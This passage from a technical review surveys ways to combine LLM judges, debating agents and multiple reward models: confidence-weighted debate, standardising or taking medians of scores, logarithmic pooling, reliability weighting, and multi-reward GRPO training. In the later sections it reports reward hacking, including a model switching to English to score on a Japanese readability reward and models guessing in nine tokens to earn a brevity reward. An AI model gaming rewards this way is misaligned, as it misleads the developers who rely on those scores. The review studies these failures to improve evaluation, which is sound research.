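Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, prove that this can help. In their mathematical model, each agent keeps a count for every possible answer and gives an answer with a probability equal to its share of the counts. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's count for each agent that gave it. Suppose every agent has a count of 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.6. Five agents answer, on average three correctly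 and two wrongly. The expected counts become 9 and 6, so the probability of being right is still 0.6. Debate of this kind can change an agent's answer, but on average it doesn't make the agent more likely to be right.

Each answer now adds its confidence instead of 1. If right answers have a confidence of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.6, the expected probability rises to about 0.617 after one round. If the confidences are swapped, it falls to about 0.583. By the theorem, the group's belief in the right answer rises on average when the agents are identical, all see one another's answers, and are more likely to be right when they are more confident.

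The condition doesn't require calibration. The theorem would still hold if all the agents were far too confident, as long as the right ones were more confident than the wrong ones. The size of that gap determines how much the debate helps.

Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to state calibrated confidence and to use the confidence of others. Across 16 comparisons, the trained debates ranged from 0.1 percentage points less accurate than a plain majority vote to 6.2 points more accurate. Some of that gain could come from the extra training alone, so they also trained agents to choose the best answer without any reward for calibration. When both kinds started from equally diverse answers, the agents trained on confidence did better in 15 of the 16 comparisons, by up to 5.2 points, which is reasonable evidence that confidence itself was useful.

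Models without such training behave differently. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran debates among ten copies of a model on GSM-Hard, which has school mathematics problems with awkwardly large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, which has multiple-choice questions in subjects such as college physics. In a control condition, each copy revised its answers without seeing the others'. The "gap" in the table is the average confidence of agents with right answers minus that of agents with wrong answers, in points.

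| Test and model | Debate: confidence | Debate: accuracy | Debate: gap | Alone: confidence | Alone: accuracy | Alone: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 97.9 | 56.1 | 2.4 | 97.7 | 54.0 | 3.4 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 98.1 | 14.4 | 1.9 | 97.9 | 37.3 | 5.9 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 89.3 | 36.9 | 7.4 | 88.1 | 32.2 | 9.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 95.1 | 59.9 | 1.4 | 93.5 | 62.2 | 4.2 |
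| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 98.9 | 59.0 | 0.5 | 98.2 | 63.5 | 2.5 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 84.7 | 43.8 | 1.5 | 85.9 | 42.4 | 3.1 |

The second row is the most extreme, with an average confidence of 98.1 and an accuracy of 14.4%. Part of that gap may be an artefact of the 350-token limit Bertalanič and Fortuna set on GSM-Hard replies, since the same limit on MMLU-Hard had left most of Ministral's debate answers unreadable until they raised it. But the model was just as confident when it worked alone and got 37.3% right, so its confidence evidently didn't track its accuracy.

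Right answers came with slightly more confidence in every row, as the theorem requires, but the gap is too small to matter. In Ministral's debates on GSM-Hard, weighting each answer by its confidence would raise the right answers' share of the vote from 14.4% to 14.6%. For Llama, which has the largest gap under debate, the share would rise from 36.9% to 38.8%. In all six cases, the gap was smaller after debate than after working alone, so debate seems to weaken the signal that is supposed to make it work.

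### Who gives way

Agents can be persuaded by an answer's popularity as well as by confidence. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's debates, they adopted the most common answer from the previous round up to 85.5% of the time. They also tended to follow the first peer on the list, but the list was in descending order of confidence, so the experiment can't separate the effect of confidence from the effect of position.

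Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied panels that judge a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 arguing for opposing claims about little-known scientific and technical developments. When human groups weighted their votes by confidence, they were right 45.8% of the time before reading the debate and 65.3% afterwards. Unweighted votes improved just as much, from 43.1% to 62.5%, so the improvement came from the debate. Weighting by confidence added 2.8 points both before and after.

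People's confidence did help predict whether they were right. After the debate, 61.3% of all human judgments were right, compared with 75.0% of those with a stated confidence of at least 85. Those confident judgments were still overconfident, since their accuracy was at least 10 points below their average stated confidence.

In the model panels, Carro and colleagues instructed each copy of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false general belief about the topic, and half the panels had a majority with the false belief. After the debate, plain voting was right 53.8% of the time with three judges and 56.3% with seven, while weighted voting was right 55.3% and 62.1% of the time. Reading the debate didn't significantly improve the accuracy of any of these panels, but the weighted results suggest that confidence occasionally let a correct minority win.

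Discussion among the judges worked less well. In panels of three, judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. Minority judges who kept their answer had been slightly more confident on average than those who switched (80.8 against 77.8). But minority judges with the right answer switched more often than those with the wrong one (29.3% against 21.1%), even though they were more confident (81.5 against 78.7). The difference in switching rates isn't statistically significant, so it doesn't show that wrong answers are more persuasive. In panels of different models, the pattern was reversed.

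### Where the debate results conflict

These studies disagree mostly because their settings differ. Zhu and colleagues found that debate with confidence helps, while Bertalanič and Fortuna found that debate mostly wastes computing power. Both teams used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so a difference in models can't explain the disagreement. Training is the more likely reason. Before training, Zhu and colleagues' debates did worse than a plain majority vote in 11 of 16 comparisons. Bertalanič and Fortuna also used confidence in the final vote only to break ties, so their results don't test weighted voting.

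Carro and colleagues' panels are harder to reconcile with the theorem. The minority judges who were right were the more confident ones, so under the theorem the discussion should have helped them. However, the theorem assumes that agents weight what they read by its confidence, and these judges seem to have paid more attention to how many others disagreed with them. They also began with opposing beliefs, whereas the theorem's agents are identical. The theorem may well be correct and still describe untrained models in a discussion poorly.

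The results roughly agree on whether multiplying votes by confidence improves on counting them. Tian and colleagues found no difference, and Carro and colleagues' human groups gained 2.8 points. The seven-judge model panels gained nearly 6 points, in a design where half the majorities had been told something false.

### Questions with known answers

These are mostly tests on questions with known answers. Each pair in JudgeBench has a correct reply, GSM-Hard has numerical answers that can be checked, and the claims in Carro and colleagues' study are true or false. Zhu and colleagues' training also depends on known answers, because it rewarded agents for being confident when they were right.

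PPE Preference comes closest to a question of value, and there the probes predicted which reply people preferred with errors of about 5 to 8 points. That makes them useful for forecasting people's preferences, but such forecasts don't settle how much each value should count. Mishra and colleagues' panel agreed less with human reviewers when the question was less factual. It agreed with them 90.8% of the time on whether a reply gave the reference answer, but only 74.5% of the time on whether the reply had dealt with the documents properly. The reviewers agreed with one another 85.3% of the time on the second question.

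If the three judges instead represented harmlessness, helpfulness and politeness, with weights of 6, 3 and 2, the arithmetic would be the same. But the theory would no longer apply, because the judges wouldn't be predicting a common answer. With a confidence of 0.80, the harmlessness judge would lose to the other two at 0.99 each, perhaps only because danger is harder to judge than politeness. A designer who gave harmlessness a weight of 6 so that it could overrule the other two would probably not want that.

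In Carro and colleagues' study, minority judges with the wrong answer were less confident than those with the right one by under three points, although their error came largely from an instruction. A judge instructed to represent a value also takes its standpoint from a prompt, so more emphatic wording might make it more confident. It would then gain votes while the 6, 3 and 2 stayed the same. A developer could test this by rewording one judge's instructions and counting how many verdicts change.

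## Judge panels that average scores

Many panels don't collect confidence ratings from their judges. Each judge rates every reply on a scale such as 1 to 10, and the system averages the ratings with equal weights. But a judge can still gain influence if its scores are more spread out than the others', as the loyalty scorer did in the exam example.

Suppose two judges rate four replies in whole numbers. The wide judge uses scores from 2 to 9, while the narrow judge gives every reply a 6 or a 7.

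| Reply | Wide judge | Narrow judge | Mean | Mean of standardised scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | **7.5** | 0.23 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | −0.35 |
| C | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | **0.26** |
| D | 2 | 7 | 4.5 | −0.13 |

The mean ranks the replies exactly as the wide judge does, although the narrow judge prefers C and D to A and B. With other scores in these ranges, the narrow judge could still shift the comparison between two replies by at most one point. It could break the wide judge's ties or turn a one-point lead into a tie, but it could not reverse the wide judge's order. If two judges' scores had these spreads and were uncorrelated, the wide judge would account for about 96% of the variation in the mean.

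Generosity has no such effect. A judge that adds two points to every reply raises all the means equally and leaves the ranking alone.

### Standardising and taking the median

One remedy is to standardise each judge's scores before averaging:

standardised score = (score − the judge's mean) ÷ the judge's standard deviation

In the example, reply C now wins. The ranking is the same as if the designer had kept the raw scores and weighted the wide judge at 0.16 and the narrow judge at 0.84.

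Standardising removes differences in spread, whatever their cause. The narrow judge may have used only two scores because the replies hardly differed on the quality it scores, and standardising then turns a trivial difference into a decisive one. It also removes the absolute level, so four dangerous replies can get the same standardised scores as four safe ones.

Another remedy is the median, which needs at least three judges, since the median of two scores is their mean. The median ignores how far the other scores are from the middle one. If a second narrow judge joins the panel, the median always lies between the two narrow judges' scores, and the wide judge affects the result only when they disagree. A judge so generous that it always gives the highest of the three scores has no influence, because the median is then the higher of the other two.

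Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026), in *Agents-as-Peers*, tested standardisation on twelve language models that scored one another's answers to 420 questions from 1 to 10. Standardising each judge's scores moved no model by more than two places, and the new ranking had a correlation of 0.979 with the old one. Correcting only for the judges' severity moved no model by more than one place. (Severity matters a little here because the ranking leaves out the scores that models gave themselves, so a harsh judge's own rank escapes its harshness.)

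Spread therefore made little difference in this study, but the conditions favoured that result. The twelve judges had instructions to use the full range, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.61. Reweighting judges changes a ranking only where they disagree, and judges assigned to different values should disagree more often.

*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests the median on a larger scale. Language models play lawyers who interview a simulated client and write a legal memo. Three judges decide which requirements on a list each lawyer met, and most scores are the share met. The benchmark uses the median of the three judges' scores. Across 168,383 three-judge observations, Zhang and colleagues calculated how much the result would change if they used the mean instead. Scores for asking the right questions and covering the right legal issues would change by more than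 0.05 in just over half of cases, and the other scores would do so in 26% to 31%.

Zhang and colleagues defend the median as analogous to majority voting. If two judges give 1 and the third gives 0, the median is 1, matching the majority, while the mean is 0.67. The median can differ from a majority vote when a score covers several requirements. If three judges each fail the lawyer on a different one of three requirements, all three scores and their median are 0.67, even though a majority passed the lawyer on every requirement.

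When a judge and the lawyer model come from the same company, the benchmark drops that judge's score and averages the other two. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are therefore scored differently from the rest of the leaderboard, and the judge whose scores are more widely spread again has more influence on their results.

The legal comparison shows how much the choice of rule matters, but not which rule is more accurate. *AGORA* compared the mean and median scores of five-judge panels with human ratings. The median's rank correlation with those ratings was slightly higher than the mean's for news summaries (0.548 against 0.543), but lower for dialogue (0.669 against 0.703) and translation (0.427 against 0.434).

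### Pooling whole score distributions

A single score also hides how sure a judge was. Before a language model writes "4", it assigns a probability to every allowed score. One judge may put nearly all its probability on 4, while another divides it among 3, 4 and 5. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) keeps these probabilities instead of reducing each judge's output to one number.

Their panel has six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. For each item, a small network reads the six distributions and gives each judge a weight, so a judge can count for more on one item than on another. The network learns these weights from human ratings. The system then combines the distributions in a logarithmic pool with a temperature of 0.7:

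q(k) ∝ [p₁(k)^a₁ × … × p₆(k)^a₆]^(1/0.7)

where p₁(k) is the first judge's probability for score k, and the weights a₁ to a₆ sum to one. The final score is the expected score, the sum of k × q(k) over all scores.

In a linear pool, the expected score is the weighted average of the judges' expected scores. Two judges with the same weight and the same expected score affect it equally, however sure each one is. In a logarithmic pool, a judge who is more certain has more influence, even at the same weight.

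Suppose two equally weighted judges use a scale from 1 to 5. The first gives score 2 a probability of 0.6, the second gives score 4 a probability of 0.6, and each puts 0.1 on every other score. The linear and logarithmic pools both give an expected score of 3.0. If the first judge becomes more confident, with 0.96 on score 2 and 0.01 on each of the others, its expected score falls from 2.5 to 2.05. The linear pool's expected score falls to 2.78, the ordinary logarithmic pool's to 2.52, and that of the logarithmic pool with a temperature of 0.7 to 2.31.

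The logarithmic pool's veto applies here too. Suppose a panel has six equally weighted judges. Five each give score 4 a probability of 0.6 and score 2 a probability of 0.2, while the sixth gives score 2 a probability of 0.97. In the logarithmic pool, score 2 overtakes score 4 if the sixth judge favors it by more than 3⁵, or 243, to 1, which happens when that judge gives score 4 a probability below about 0.004. In the linear pool, score 2 can't overtake score 4, because the sixth judge's probabilities for the two scores would have to differ by more than 5 × 0.4 = 2.

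Liu and colleagues tested the system on five datasets with two scales each. Its average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.383, compared with 0.304 for a logarithmic pool with equal weights. The learned weights probably account for most of this gain, since both systems use a logarithmic pool. In a separate comparison with the same kind of network, switching from linear to logarithmic pooling raised the correlation from 0.383 to 0.407.

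Simpler alternatives came close to the learned weights. The best single judge for each test averaged 0.341, and so did fixed weights that give less influence to judges whose errors are large or similar to other judges' errors. The learned weights' lead over either could be due to chance. With six more tests, the lead over the best single judge became clearer, at 0.039, but the lead over the fixed weights was still uncertain.

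The best rule also varied from task to task:

| Task and scale | Equal weights | Fixed weights | Learned weights | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, 1–5 | 0.408 | 0.429 | **0.543** | 0.409 |
| Summaries, 1–10 | 0.640 | **0.649** | 0.610 | 0.566 |
| Dialogue, 1–5 | 0.311 | **0.493** | 0.436 | 0.468 |
| Translation, 1–5 | 0.002 | 0.038 | 0.038 | **0.141** |
| Translation, 1–10 | 0.150 | 0.179 | **0.229** | 0.180 |

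Liu and colleagues attribute the logarithmic pool's poor results for translation on the shorter scale to a weak judge. Keeping only two judges and retraining raised the correlation to 0.165. The weak judge's veto probably explains the failure with equal weights, but it can hardly explain the correlation of 0.038 with learned weights, because the network had already given that judge almost no weight.

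Adding a good judge can also make a panel worse. COMET, a specialised translation scorer, reached a correlation of 0.433 alone on the 1–10 scale. When Liu and colleagues added it to a smaller learned panel, the panel's correlation fell from 0.247 to 0.162, though an equal-weight logarithmic pool that included COMET reached 0.393.

The best way to combine judges' outputs also depends on the number of human labels. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compares simple weighting rules with a table that learns a separate answer for every combination of judges' outputs. On real data, the simple rules had lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and clearly lower error in 11 of those. On artificial data where the right answer depended on a six-way interaction between judges, the table had lower error once there were enough labels to fill its cells.

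### Weighting judges by estimated reliability

*AGORA* estimates reliability without human labels, as the method for moral ratings did, but separately for each dimension, such as a summary's coherence or relevance. Its model comes from educational testing. Each item has a hidden quality θ, and the probability that a judge gives it a rating of at least k is

P(rating ≥ k) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(αθ − βₖ)))

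The number α is the judge's reliability on that dimension, and the thresholds βₖ describe how it uses the scale. If a judge's threshold for "at least 4" is 0 and its α is 3, then 5% of items one unit below average quality score 4 or higher, as do 95% of items one unit above. If α is 0.3, the figures are 43% and 57%, so the rating carries little information.

The fitting again uses expectation maximisation. A judge's weight in the final estimate is roughly α² times a factor that is largest for items near the judge's thresholds. A judge that uses a narrow range of scores can therefore have a lot of influence if its step from 6 to 7 separates good items from bad ones, while a judge that uses a wide range has little influence if its scores are mostly noise.

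The method beats the mean only if it has enough items to estimate the reliabilities. *AGORA* measures accuracy by the squared correlation with the hidden quality, and proves that estimation errors cost about κ/N on N items, where κ depends on the panel. The mean has nothing to estimate, but it falls short of the best possible accuracy by a fixed amount Δ. Reliability weighting is therefore expected to win when

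N > κ ÷ Δ

In a simplified version of the model, when the judges' reliabilities are fairly similar, Δ grows with the square of their relative variation. Halving that variation means the method needs about four times as many items.

For example, suppose five judges' ratings have correlations of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 with the true quality. The best weights on their standardised ratings run from 8% for the worst judge to 39% for the best. These weights give an accuracy of 0.793, compared with 0.744 for equal weights. According to the theorem's large-sample approximation, estimated weights have a 50% chance of beating equal weights with 23 items and a 90% chance with 53.

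On real data, *AGORA* tested 100 random panels of five judges drawn from ten models. The table gives rank correlations with human ratings as the method's parts are added one at a time.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.543 | 0.703 | 0.434 |
| Thresholds only | 0.551 | 0.703 | 0.435 |
| Thresholds and reliabilities | 0.564 | 0.718 | 0.439 |
| Full method, with correlations between dimensions | 0.568 | 0.729 | 0.439 |

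The full method beat the mean in at least 95% of panels, but only slightly. Correcting only for how judges use the scale gained almost nothing. Together with Margalit and colleagues' result, this suggests that spread is a minor problem when competent judges all measure the same quality.

### Nine judges, two effective votes

Like Dawid and Skene's method, *AGORA* assumes that judges' errors are independent. If n judges' errors all have variance σ² and correlation ρ, the error in their average has variance

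σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

However many judges join, this never falls below σ²ρ. The same formula gives the number of independent judges that would do equally well, the *effective* number of votes:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Kohli had nine judges from seven model families evaluate sentence pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

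All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one. The best single judge was right 71.8% of the time, almost as often as the panel's majority. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of two other judges, raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

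The six judges in *JudgeMoE* had even more correlated errors, with an average correlation of 0.78. By the same formula, they are worth about 1.2 votes. The smaller panel of three, with a correlation of 0.71, is also worth about 1.2.

Judges who score similarly gain weight that nobody assigned, as the correlated scores in the dean's index did. Suppose four judges have equal spreads and a stated weight of a quarter each. Three have scores correlated at 0.6, and the fourth is independent of them. The squared correlation between a judge's scores and the panel average is 0.64 for each of the three and 0.13 for the fourth. By this measure, each of the three is nearly five times as important as the fourth.

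Choosing judges from different companies doesn't reliably prevent this. In Kohli's study, the three most correlated pairs were all from different families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. *AGORA* tested panels containing two judges from the same family and found that its method still beat the mean in 96% of them. That result supports the method's accuracy on those benchmarks, but judges from different families can also form a bloc, and a method that learns reliability from agreement may give that bloc more weight.

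### Rewriting answers to reveal a shared bias

Judges may agree because an answer is good, or because they all like long, well-formatted answers. Shin and Sala (2026) prove in *VoirDire* that scores alone can't always distinguish these reasons. In their simplest model, each judge's score is a mixture of two hidden factors, quality and a surface feature, which vary independently and equally. Swapping the factors' labels doesn't change the pattern of scores, so even unlimited data couldn't reveal which factor was quality.

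Their method adds an experiment. It rewrites some answers to change only surface features, for example by removing redundancy while keeping every claim, and has the same judges score both versions. If d is the list of the judges' score changes for one pair, the matrix G averages the products d dᵀ over all pairs. The method first reduces the parts of the scores that respond most to the rewrites. It then chooses the weights w that maximise

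variance of the combined score across answers ÷ (wᵀGw + ρ|w|²)

where ρ is here a tuning constant. Spread counts in a judge's favour only to the extent that it exceeds the judge's reaction to surface changes. A judge that merely stretches its scale enlarges both quantities, so the stretching largely cancels.

The method did better than the other aggregation rules on eleven of twelve datasets. The largest improvement was on Yelp reviews, where its average error was 26.8% lower than the next-best method's. On the other five datasets with numerical scores, it was 2.5% to 5% lower. On yes-or-no and preference tasks, accuracy rose by up to 5.3 points but fell by 0.8 points on one dataset. The method still needs some human labels to choose its settings and the kinds of rewrite, and it can't detect a bias that none of the rewrites target.

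### Judges assigned to different values

Most of these methods treat disagreement between judges as error. That makes sense when all the judges rate coherence, but not when one judge rates helpfulness and another harmlessness, since a reply can deserve a 9 from one and a 2 from the other.

The median is the clearest example of a method that works poorly when judges score different qualities. If judges for helpfulness, politeness and harmlessness give 9, 9 and 1, the median is 9, and the only judge checking for danger has no effect. Weighting judges by reliability could have a similar effect over many replies. If *AGORA*'s model were given these three judges as raters of a single quality, and helpfulness and politeness scores usually rose together, it would probably treat the harmlessness judge as unreliable. The formula for effective votes doesn't carry over either, because it counts shared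 errors about one answer.

Pooling score distributions has a related problem, because a 4 for helpfulness and a 4 for harmlessness measure different things, and multiplying their probabilities doesn't combine evidence about a single quality. A designer could still learn weights for the expected scores from people's overall verdicts on replies. The value judgement would then come from those verdicts, as it did with the fitted exponents for language models.

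Standardising scores is still useful, but it involves a value judgement. With stated weights of 0.5 each, it makes a typical difference in helpfulness count as much as a typical difference in harmlessness. The designer should make that choice deliberately. Calculating each judge's mean and standard deviation once, on a fixed set of prompts, at least keeps the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness from changing with every batch.

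Methods for combining judges that score the same quality are still justified *within* each value. A designer with three helpfulness judges and one harmlessness judge could first combine the three helpfulness scores, by taking their median or weighting them by estimated reliability, and then apply the stated weights to the two values. Averaging all four scores equally would give helpfulness 75% of the weight because it had more judges.

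Scores should be standardised after the judges for each value have been combined. If the three helpfulness judges' scores are standardised first, each has a standard deviation of 1, but with correlations of 0.6 their average has a standard deviation of only 0.86. Helpfulness would then lose influence because the designer used more judges to measure it.

*AGORA* suits this arrangement because it produces a separate score for each dimension. However, its last component uses ratings on one dimension to adjust estimates on another. If helpful replies are usually harmless too, a very helpful but dangerous reply would score as somewhat safer than it would on its harmlessness ratings alone. Turning that component off lowered rank correlation by at most 0.011 in the tests above.

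Shin and Sala's rewriting test also works within each value, as long as the designer chooses the rewrites for that value. Making a blunt reply gentler shouldn't change the score it gets from a judge of dangerous chemistry, but it should change the score it gets from a judge of politeness.

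## Several reward models in one training run

A developer can train a single model on several rewards at once instead of combining specialists at answering time. Each reward model scores answers for one value, and training uses a weighted sum of the scores. Only one model then writes the reply, so no specialist can gain influence by being more confident than the others. But a reward whose scores vary more from answer to answer still gains influence, as the wide judge did in the panel.

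The effect is easiest to see in *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a common way to train language models by reinforcement learning. For each prompt:

1. The model writes a group of answers.
2. Every reward model scores every answer, and the program adds up each answer's scores.
3. The program standardises the totals within the group. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

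The rewards reach the model only through the advantage, so a natural measure of a reward's influence is its correlation with the advantage.

### Weight times spread

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out this correlation for a large group of answers. Let σᵢ be the standard deviation of reward Rᵢ within the group and σ that of the total. The advantage is

A = (R₁ + … + Rₙ − mean of the total) ÷ σ

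If the rewards are uncorrelated, Rᵢ varies together only with its own term in the sum, so its covariance with A is σᵢ² ÷ σ. Dividing by the standard deviations of Rᵢ and A, which are σᵢ and 1, gives

correlation(Rᵢ, A) = σᵢ ÷ σ, where σ = √(σ₁² + … + σₙ²)

For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, σ is √26, or about 5.1, and the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98.

A stated weight multiplies its reward's standard deviation, so with weights the formula becomes

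correlation(Rᵢ, A) = wᵢσᵢ ÷ √(w₁²σ₁² + … + wₙ²σₙ²)

With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the products in the example are 0.8 and 1.0, and the correlations are 0.62 and 0.78. The second reward still has more influence, even with a fifth of the weight. The two rewards would have equal influence at weights of about 0.83 and 0.17.

Conflict between the rewards makes this worse. Suppose the same two rewards have equal weights and a correlation of −0.3. The narrow reward's correlation with the advantage is then about −0.10, so training tends to make answers that score well on it less probable, even though its weight is positive. In this example, the narrow reward's correlation with the advantage is negative whenever the correlation between the two rewards is below −0.2.

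### A Japanese translation in English

Ichihara and colleagues trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward, BLEURT, scored the accuracy of the translation, and the other, jReadability, scored how easy the Japanese was to read. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese at all. Given a passage about technology and working from home, it scored 0.99 for readability with a reply in English: "Over the past ten years, our lives have changed a lot because of technology".

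The researchers' remedy, MO-GRPO, standardises each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. The last column of the table shows how often GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, rated the trained model's translations better than the untrained model's.

| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Accuracy (BLEURT) | Readability | Preferred to untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
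| Rewards summed, then standardised | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Each reward standardised, then summed | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

On the test texts, Llama's readability scores were 2.4 to 3.4 times as spread out as its accuracy scores, depending on the type of text. If the ratio among answers to one prompt were 3, and the two rewards were uncorrelated, the formula would give a correlation with the advantage of 0.95 for readability and 0.32 for accuracy.

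The problem came partly from spread and partly from a loophole in the readability reward. In a similar test with Chinese, 68.7% of Llama's outputs weren't in Chinese after training on the summed rewards, compared with 5.6% under MO-GRPO. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for answers in the wrong language, the shares fell to 1.2% and 0.6%, and GPT-4o-mini rated the two methods almost equally. A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, showed no clear trade-off between accuracy and readability even with summed rewards.

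### Where the weights go

After separate standardisation, every reward has a standard deviation of 1, so two uncorrelated rewards each have a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage, whatever their original scales. Ichihara and colleagues tested only equal weights. A developer who wants unequal weights has to apply them after standardisation. Multiplying the harmlessness reward by 0.3 beforehand has no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the 0.3.

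*RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) compared the two orders on a 7-billion-parameter model trained to answer medical questions, with heavier weights on essential criteria. The model's final score was 0.026 when the weights were applied first and 0.213 when they were applied second. Each order was run only once, but the result suggests that weights set in a configuration file can have no effect.

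Separate standardisation can also keep training from improving either of two conflicting rewards. Ichihara and colleagues combined a general quality reward, of a kind known to give long answers higher scores, with a reward for staying close to a reference length. Under MO-GRPO, Llama's scores on both ended almost exactly where they began. The researchers consider this the right outcome when both rewards matter. A designer who cared more about quality would have to give that reward more weight.

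*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends standardising rewards separately when their scales are very different, and notes that TRL, a library for training language models, has a setting for this. According to the guide, each reward then contributes in proportion to its weight. That describes how the advantage is calculated, but what the model learns also depends on how easy each reward is to earn.

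### The easier objective

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, also standardise each reward separately. They then apply the weights and standardise the result again across the whole batch of prompts. In one experiment, they trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on competition mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens.

Liu and colleagues report that when one objective is much easier than another, models often concentrate on it "regardless of the assigned weights". Keeping an answer short, for example, is much easier than getting it right. With the weight on correctness fixed at 1, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference.

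Their solution is to *condition* the easier reward on the harder one, so a short answer earns the length reward only if it is also correct. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of over-long answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The model had scored 55.4% on AIME before training, so GDPO without the condition had lowered its accuracy there slightly, although it raised accuracy on the four other mathematics tests. Once the length reward was conditional, lowering its weight made over-long answers steadily more common, as expected.

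Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, explain why giving a reward a small weight often fails to limit its influence. Suppose a developer gives correctness a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1, and the model writes four wrong answers to a hard problem, two of them short. The totals are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, which standardise to 1, 1, −1 and −1. A brevity weight of 0.5 or 0.001 would give the same result, because all four answers get the same correctness score and differ only in brevity. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes the same problem with a small extra reward for AI agents: "The coefficient is cancelled; what remains is the variance structure."

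Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with a brevity reward for answers under 200 tokens. The table gives the share of test problems that the model solved at least once in four attempts.

| Training signal | Problems solved | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 7.6% | 497 |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Correctness and brevity, equal weights | 22.0% | 9 |
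| Correctness 0.9, brevity 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 |
| Each reward standardised separately | 21.7% | 9 |
| Brevity counted only for correct answers | 58.1% | 175 |

With nine tokens, the model was guessing. Separate standardisation didn't help, because a guess reliably earned the brevity reward. In the last row, a wrong answer earns nothing, a correct long answer earns half the maximum reward, and a correct short answer earns the maximum.

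Small weights don't always fail. In another test, the second reward went to any answer that was a negative number. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 kept Qwen3-4B at 61.6%, but the smaller Qwen3-1.7B fell to 4.0%, so a weight that is safe for one model may be unsafe for another.

Conditioning works well here because nobody wants a short wrong answer. Helpfulness and harmlessness don't have such an obvious order. A refusal is easy to write and nearly always harmless, so harmlessness is probably the easier reward. If harmlessness counted only for helpful replies, refusing to help a poisoner would earn nothing, while a full recipe would still earn the helpfulness reward. A designer could instead count helpfulness only when a reply is harmless enough. That would keep helpfulness from offsetting harm, but the threshold for "harmless enough" would then determine the outcome in many cases that the stated weights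 were supposed to decide.

In *ORPG*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained on helpfulness and harmlessness, treating them as equally important. Averaged over three datasets, GDPO scored 5.17 for helpfulness and 6.44 for harmlessness, barely above the 5.11 and 6.41 from summed rewards. Their own method calculates a separate *gradient* for each reward, which is the change to the model's parameters that would raise that reward fastest. Even after the scores have been standardised to have equal spread, one gradient can be much larger than the other and dominate the update. Reducing this imbalance and removing the conflicting parts of the gradients raised the scores to 5.59 and 6.90.

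### Failures that other scores make up for

Averaging also lets a high score on one reward offset a failure on another. Montero and colleagues call this *constraint neglect*. Suppose one answer has standardised scores of 2, 2 and −2.5 for accuracy, clarity and safety, and another has 0.5 on all three. Both average 0.5, so training reinforces them equally, although the first answer is one of the least safe in its group.

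RVPO replaces the average with a soft minimum:

combined score = −(1/k) × ln(average of exp(−k × Zᵢ))

where Zᵢ is the standardised score on reward i. When k is close to zero, this is the ordinary average, and as k grows it approaches the lowest score. With k = 1, the balanced answer keeps its 0.5 and the unsafe one falls to −1.42. Safety then has about 98% of the influence on the unsafe answer's combined score.

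Montero and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on medical questions, each with its own list of 5 to 17 criteria that GPT-4o-mini marked as met or not met. They tested the models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions, and averaged the scores over five training runs. The table gives the best score during training and the score at the end. In the last two columns, GPT-4o-mini gave each answer one overall mark instead of judging each criterion.

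| Model size | GDPO: best | GDPO: end | RVPO: best | RVPO: end | Overall mark: best | Overall mark: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.178 | 0.111 | 0.180 | 0.154 | 0.167 | 0.072 |
| 7 billion | 0.192 | 0.022 | 0.214 | 0.152 | 0.196 | 0.160 |
| 14 billion | 0.207 | 0.042 | 0.254 | 0.217 | 0.242 | 0.143 |

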